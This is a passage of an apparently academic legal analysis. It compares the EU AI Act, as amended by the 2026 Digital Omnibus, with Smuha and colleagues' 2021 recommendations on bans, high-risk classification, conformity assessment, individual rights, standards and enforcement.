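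The Act's own reasoning supports a broader ban. A recital justifies the ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools by citing the doubtful science behind it and the imbalance of power in those settings. Both reasons also apply to police interviews, where the science is no better and a suspect has less power than most employees. The exception for the police seems to reflect political compromise more than principle.

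Biometric categorisation sorts people by their physical features. Smuha and colleagues feared that the police would use it in public to pick out religious or sexual minorities, and asked for a ban without exceptions. The Act bans anyone, including companies, from using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It still allows sorting people by age or sex.

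The ban also does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read broadly, this would exempt the users the response raised concerns about. The recitals suggest a narrower meaning, since their example is sorting images by hair or eye colour.

The legislature went further than Smuha and colleagues had asked by banning the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases. They had used Clearview AI as an example of the dangers of AI but had not requested a specific ban on its methods.

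### Who can add a ban?

Smuha and colleagues thought it premature to fix the list of bans, because people often recognise a harmful use of AI only once someone has tried it. They wanted the Commission to be able to add bans after public consultation, and warned that adding them through a new law could take years. Under the Act, the Commission must review the list every year, but only the legislature can change it.

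In 2026, the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A provider breaks them if it sells a system for this purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A user breaks them only by deliberately making such material.

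The legislature passed this amendment about eight months after the Commission proposed it, which weakens the argument that legislation is too slow. But few politicians wanted to defend "nudification" apps, and a ban on something police forces or large companies valued would probably take longer.

This proposal may also conflict with the EU treaties, which let the legislature delegate power only over the "non-essential" elements of a law. A ban on a whole practice is hard to describe as non-essential. Democracy, Smuha and colleagues' own third pillar, is another reason to leave such decisions to an elected parliament.

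### The high-risk list and the way off it

Annex III lists high-risk uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Commission can add uses under these headings but not new headings. Smuha and colleagues objected that some dangerous systems fit under none of them, such as high-frequency trading algorithms, which can destabilise markets. EU financial law already regulates algorithmic trading, so their stronger argument is that nobody can foresee which fields AI will spread to next.

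Their example of place-based crime prediction is stronger. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have patrolled one more and so recorded more offences there. A model trained on those records predicts more crime in that district, so the police patrol it even more and record more offences, which seems to confirm the prediction. Residents face more police stops even though the model used no data about them as individuals. The proposal's list covered systems that assess individuals, and the legislature did not add place-based ones.

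The Act now bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The European Commission interprets this ban as generally not covering predictions of where crimes will occur. A police force could therefore replace a banned system that scores people with one that scores the streets where they live. The replacement would be neither banned nor expressly listed as high-risk.

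In 2021 Smuha and colleagues also predicted that providers would find "creative ways" to argue that their systems were not on the list. The Act gives them an official way to do so. The Council, which represents the member states, proposed an exception in December 2022, and the Parliament kept the idea. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must show that at least one of four conditions applies:

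- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgement itself, although it must document its reasons and register the system.

The exception is narrower than Smuha and Yeung's account suggests, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants profiles them, so its provider cannot use the exception. A tool that only turns CVs into a table probably qualifies for it.

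A tool that summarises asylum applications is a harder case. The provider could call the summary preparatory, but if the summary omits an arrest on which the claim depends, the official may refuse a genuine refugee without seeing the evidence. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) devote a section to the exception. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines exempt a component of a larger system from high-risk status only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

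Smuha and Yeung argue that self-assessment undermines the legal certainty that was supposed to be the advantage of a list. They are right, but the complaint is awkward for Smuha because a change she and her colleagues proposed in 2021 would also have made the law less certain. They had asked the Commission to supplement the list with broad risk criteria like those that trigger an impact assessment under the GDPR.

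The two positions are compatible if we consider who bears the uncertainty. The 2021 suggestion would have made every listed system high-risk and left the providers of unlisted systems unsure whether the high-risk rules applied to them. Article 6(3) keeps unlisted systems outside those rules but allows exceptions for listed ones, so the uncertainty falls on the people whom listed systems affect. Smuha and colleagues can consistently prefer the first arrangement, because they think that whoever interferes with rights should have to justify it. But then their objection to Article 6(3) is that the exception reduces protection, which has little to do with legal certainty.

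Under their alternative, a company that misjudged a broad criterion could also unknowingly sell a high-risk system without the required documentation, testing or CE mark. If providers applied the criteria themselves, they would have the same discretion that Smuha and colleagues criticise elsewhere. The criteria would work better if a regulator applied them and announced the result in advance, but this would be close to a list that the regulator can extend.

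### General-purpose models

Neither the proposal nor Smuha and colleagues discussed general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The legislature added rules for these models after ChatGPT became popular in late 2022. Smuha and colleagues' approach would classify software by the domain in which people use it, which is a problem for general-purpose models because the same model can write a poem, rank job applicants and summarise an asylum claim.

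Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate and test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

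Smuha and Yeung call this threshold "rather arbitrary". It measures computation, which depends on the size of both the model and the training data, although they describe it as a measure of the size of the training data. A common rule of thumb estimates computation as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just below the threshold, and doubling the training data would put it well above.

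They are right that a model can be dangerous below the threshold, and that nothing important happens at exactly 10^25. But any numerical threshold is arbitrary in this sense, including a speed limit, and this one gives developers the certainty that Article 6(3) does not. It also creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or number of users.

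Two of their other objections are harder to answer. They point out that simple rule-based systems can also pose systemic risks, so it makes little sense to reserve the category for general-purpose models. They also cite the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who observes that the industry is moving towards smaller but more powerful models. If these stay below the threshold and the Commission does not designate them, more of the burden falls on companies that build products with them. A start-up that turns such a model into software for ranking job applicants must meet all the high-risk requirements itself, while the model's developer has only the basic duties.

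## Who checks compliance, who can complain and who has a say: the recommendations and their outcome

In most cases, the start-up also decides for itself whether it has met those requirements. Smuha and colleagues saw this as a threat to the rule of law, their second pillar, and feared that the proposal would amount to "little more than self-regulation". Lawyers have long worried about officials with too much discretion, and Smuha and colleagues extended that worry to companies, because a rule hardly binds a provider that interprets it, applies it to its own product and certifies the result.

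Self-assessment alone does not prove the charge. Many people calculate their own income tax, but the tax still binds them because the tax office audits some returns, checks them against bank and employer records, and fines people who cheat. The Act has comparable penalties. An authority can order a system off the market, and under most of the high-risk rules, a violation can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

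Independent evidence is harder to get. Smuha and colleagues thought authorities would mostly read the provider's data and documents, with only a residual power to test the system, and so could not tell whether the documents matched the software. They do not discuss the EU's general law on market surveillance, which lets authorities buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. That power helps authorities check ranking software that anyone can buy, but it is much less useful for a system that a company builds for one police force.

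### Breast implants and toys

Smuha and colleagues' main evidence against CE marking is the scandal over the French company PIP, which sold more than 400,000 breast implants worldwide filled with cheap industrial silicone, in violation of their CE mark. They argue that if CE marking failed even with a notified body involved, self-certification deserves less trust still.

The case also counts against their own request for more outside assessment, because PIP had an outside assessor, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland had audited PIP's quality system for years, but it did not test the implants, and PIP hid the industrial silicone from the auditors. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

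An auditor who only reads a company's description of its own procedures could make the same mistake with AI. To check the ranking software properly, the auditor would have to run it on job applications that the provider had not chosen. Under the Act, a notified body examines the documentation first and does its own tests only if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. PIP was a deliberate fraud, though, so the case is weak evidence of how well the CE mark works for honest manufacturers.

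Toy recalls seem to offer broader evidence. Larson and Jordan found that recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where toymakers can usually assess their own products, than in the United States. American manufacturers also issue their own certificates, but must base them on tests by a third-party laboratory, according to the *FAQs* of the CPSC, the US consumer safety regulator.

Other differences could explain much of the gap. The European figures come from notices sent in by many national authorities and the American ones from a single agency, according to the testing company STC's *Recall Summary* (2024). The rules also differ. The European consumer body ANEC (2010) opposed international compromises that might have let in toys that were illegal in Europe. If the EU bans more toys, its authorities will recall more, even if the toys on sale are equally dangerous in both places.

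Recall counts are hard to interpret, as Australia's example shows. Catherine Niven of the Australian university QUT counted 652 recalls of children's products in Australia between 2011 and 2017, and 668 in the United States, a market 18 times larger. Relative to market size, Australia had nearly 18 times as many recalls, a gap as large as the one Larson and Jordan found. Niven describes Australia as relying on recalls instead of preventing the sale of unsafe products. This fits the theory that weak checks before sale lead to more recalls, but a regulator that was quicker to order recalls could produce similar figures. Injury rates would be better evidence, as would a comparison of American recalls before and after third-party testing became compulsory.

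Smuha and colleagues asked for outside checks on more systems, especially those that police and migration authorities use and those with little scientific basis, such as polygraphs and emotion recognition. The legislature granted a small part of this by extending the outside check from remote biometric identification to emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. But a provider that fully follows harmonised standards can choose to assess itself instead, so the notified bodies that carry out the outside checks may have little of this work left once those standards exist. Providers of polygraphs and asylum tools still assess themselves, although the Commission can extend the outside check to them.

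Smuha and colleagues also wanted tighter limits on a state's power to authorise unassessed systems for reasons such as public security. The Act now lets the police start using such a system in an emergency and ask for authorisation afterwards. If the authority refuses, the police must stop using it at once and discard the results.

### Human oversight and the VioGén figures

As another check once a high-risk system is in use, the Act requires providers to design it so that people can oversee it and override its output. Smuha and colleagues doubted that this would often work. Developers use data mining to find patterns that people cannot see, so a person may be unable to tell a mistake from a surprising but correct result. People also tend to trust a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias.

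As evidence, Smuha and colleagues cite fourteen women who died in 2014 after reporting their aggressor and receiving low or non-specific risk ratings from VioGén, the Spanish police's system. They put total deaths that year at fifteen and took both figures from a 2020 report by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Official Spanish statistics record more than fifty women killed by partners or former partners that year, so the figure of fifteen presumably covers only women who had gone to the police.

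The figures also omit how many women received each rating, so the groups' death rates can't be compared. Suppose the police had assessed 50,000 women and rated 48,000 of them at low or non-specific risk. Fourteen deaths in that group would be about 1 in 3,400, and one death among the other women would be 1 in 2,000, so the ratings would have had some predictive value. If the police had put only 40,000 women in the lower-risk group, that group would have had the higher death rate, at about 1 in 2,900 against 1 in 10,000. Even then the ratings might have been sound, because the police give more protection to women with higher ratings, and that protection may have saved lives.

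The figures also don't show that officers relied too much on the system. Showing that would require knowing how often officers disagreed with a rating and who was right. The figures do show that a "low risk" rating is a poor reason to stop paying attention, since most of the deaths may occur in the large group with low ratings.

Smuha and colleagues asked for training for decision-makers, logs, and clear procedures for review and redress. The legislature adopted some of these. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs for at least six months. But they do not have to set up a procedure for reviewing decisions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed a more general duty to train staff. Organisations must now "support the development of AI literacy" but do not have to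 guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The proposal required two people to confirm any match from a biometric identification system. Smuha and colleagues pointed out that this would achieve little if both looked at the same screen. The Act requires them to verify the match separately, but EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for the authorities most likely to use such a system against someone: police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

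### What a rejected applicant can do

Smuha and colleagues criticised the proposal for leaving out "ordinary people". It imposed duties on providers and users of AI systems but gave no rights to the people those systems affected. Under the proposal, a job applicant rejected by ranking software could not complain, demand information or claim compensation.

Under the Act, the employer must tell her that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about her. Article 86 also entitles her to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer might tell her that the software gave her a low score because of a gap in her employment history, and that a recruiter read only the top fifty applications.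 This would help her argue that the software discriminates against mothers. But she has no right to the fuller information that the provider gives the employer, which Smuha and colleagues had wanted her to have.

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. This right is generous in one respect, since a campaign group can complain about a system that never affected it. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must investigate as far as appropriate and tell the complainant the outcome, and a complainant who disagrees can go to court. Smuha and colleagues had asked for a mechanism like the GDPR's.

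Smuha, Yeung and colleagues asked for a right not to be subjected to banned or non-compliant systems, but the legislature did not grant it. With that right, an employer's duty to regulators would have become a duty to the job applicant herself. Depending on where she lives, a national court may still let her rely on the employer's duties when she sues for damages.

In 2021, Smuha and colleagues hoped that separate liability rules would fill part of this gap. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

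A new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software. It applies only to harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not to a rejected job application. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, which may help a bank's customers but probably not job applicants. Rejected applicants seeking compensation mostly have to rely on discrimination law and the GDPR.

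### The public database

Smuha and colleagues also wanted the EU's public database of high-risk systems to contain more information, including each system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. The proposal already required providers to upload the instructions for use, which must cover these points, so the gap was smaller than they suggested. But it exempted systems for law enforcement, migration and border control from this requirement. Their complaint is therefore right for the systems that worried them most, such as their example of a system for detecting irregular immigration.

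The Act keeps that exemption and puts the entries for such systems in a section the public cannot see. Elsewhere it goes further than the proposal by also requiring public authorities to register the high-risk systems they use and summarise their impact assessments.

Providers that use the Article 6(3) exception to take a listed system out of the high-risk category must register it too. The Commission's draft of the Omnibus would have abolished this duty. The legislature kept it, calling registration crucial for "public accountability", but deleted two items from the form, including the summary of the provider's reasons. Visitors to the database can now see that a provider considers its recruitment tool "preparatory" but cannot see why, though authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

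### Who writes the standards

The complaint about democracy, the third pillar, mainly concerns the harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, which write them, are private associations of national standards bodies, and experts whom companies pay to attend do much of the work. Smuha and colleagues point out that consumer and civil society groups have a right to take part but often lack the money and technical knowledge to do so.

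Some technical questions are also political. A standard on accuracy for ranking software, for example, might have to specify whether providers must compare error rates between ethnic groups and how large a difference is tolerable. The European Parliament can object to a standard but cannot veto it. Until recently, people usually had to pay to read one. In 2024, in a case mainly about toy safety standards, the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to them because harmonised standards are part of EU law.

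Smuha and colleagues are less accurate when they say that notified bodies "entirely" define the technical rules for conformity assessment. The standards organisations write most of those rules, and notified bodies apply them.

Smuha, Yeung and colleagues wanted the public to have a say when the Commission revises the high-risk list, the people subjected to a system to help judge whether its residual risk is acceptable, and public-interest groups to help write standards. The legislature created no right to take part in revising the list or judging residual risk. The Commission normally publishes draft changes to the list for comment, and a recital suggests that providers involve outside stakeholders in risk management "when relevant", but providers are not required to.

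The Act calls for balanced representation in standard-setting and sets up an advisory forum with members from industry, small companies, universities and civil society. The Commission chooses most of the members and must consult the forum before requesting a standard. But the forum can only advise, and the Commission made its first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the forum existed. A charity also gains little from a committee seat if it cannot pay someone to fill it. Smuha and colleagues blame a lack of resources, so funding would probably help more than further rights to be consulted.

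There is a good case for leaving much of the detail to standards committees. Engineers know better than legislators how to test whether software withstands an attack. Standards also save money, especially for small companies, which can follow a published method instead of paying lawyers to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means. In the Omnibus, the legislature asked for further standards that would let companies comply with both the Act and other product laws without repeating tests and paperwork.

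The case for self-assessment is similar. Notified bodies charge fees, and providers might wait months for an assessment if every system in the annex needed one. Providers also choose and pay their notified body, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Smuha and colleagues noticed the fees and wanted national authorities to supervise these bodies, but an authority that can supervise them well could also inspect the riskiest systems itself.

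Speed is a weaker argument for standards. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and in July 2026 the legislature gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Wider participation would probably have slowed the work further. One solution is to divide the work, so that engineers decide how to measure a difference in error rates and a public body decides how large a difference to allow. The Act partly allows this, because the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights.

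### New dates and missing authorities

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the legislature adopted it on 8 July 2026. It postponed the requirements for the high-risk systems in the annex to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when the standards were ready, with these dates as the latest possible, but the legislature made the dates fixed.

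The delay also affects the rejected applicant. The employer's duty to inform her starts in December 2027. Her right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, but she may not be able to use it until December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define them do not apply until then. She can already complain about a banned practice.

Older systems have a longer exemption. If a company sells the first copy of its ranking software in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to new employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Few companies leave their software unchanged for long, but the rule benefits those that launch early and put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

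The Omnibus also changed the powers of bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities. Under the original Act, these bodies could request documents about a high-risk system directly from the company. Now they must ask the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain the documents without undue delay. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws, and their access is no longer limited to high-risk systems. But an equality body that suspects the ranking software of discrimination now depends on another authority, which may have different priorities or too few staff.

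Smuha and colleagues warned in 2021 that enforcement relied too heavily on national authorities. They pointed to the GDPR, where a lack of resources had weakened protection three years after the law took effect. The Omnibus moves some enforcement to the Commission's AI Office, which now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office must say within four months whether it will, but no such deadline applies when an individual complains.

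Everything else remains with the member states, which had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their authorities. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By mid-June, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act, counted nine countries that had appointed both required authorities, twelve that had partly done so, and six that had appointed none. The Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and staff, but sets no minimum. In a country without a market surveillance authority, the rejected applicant cannot use the right to complain because there is no authority to receive the complaint.
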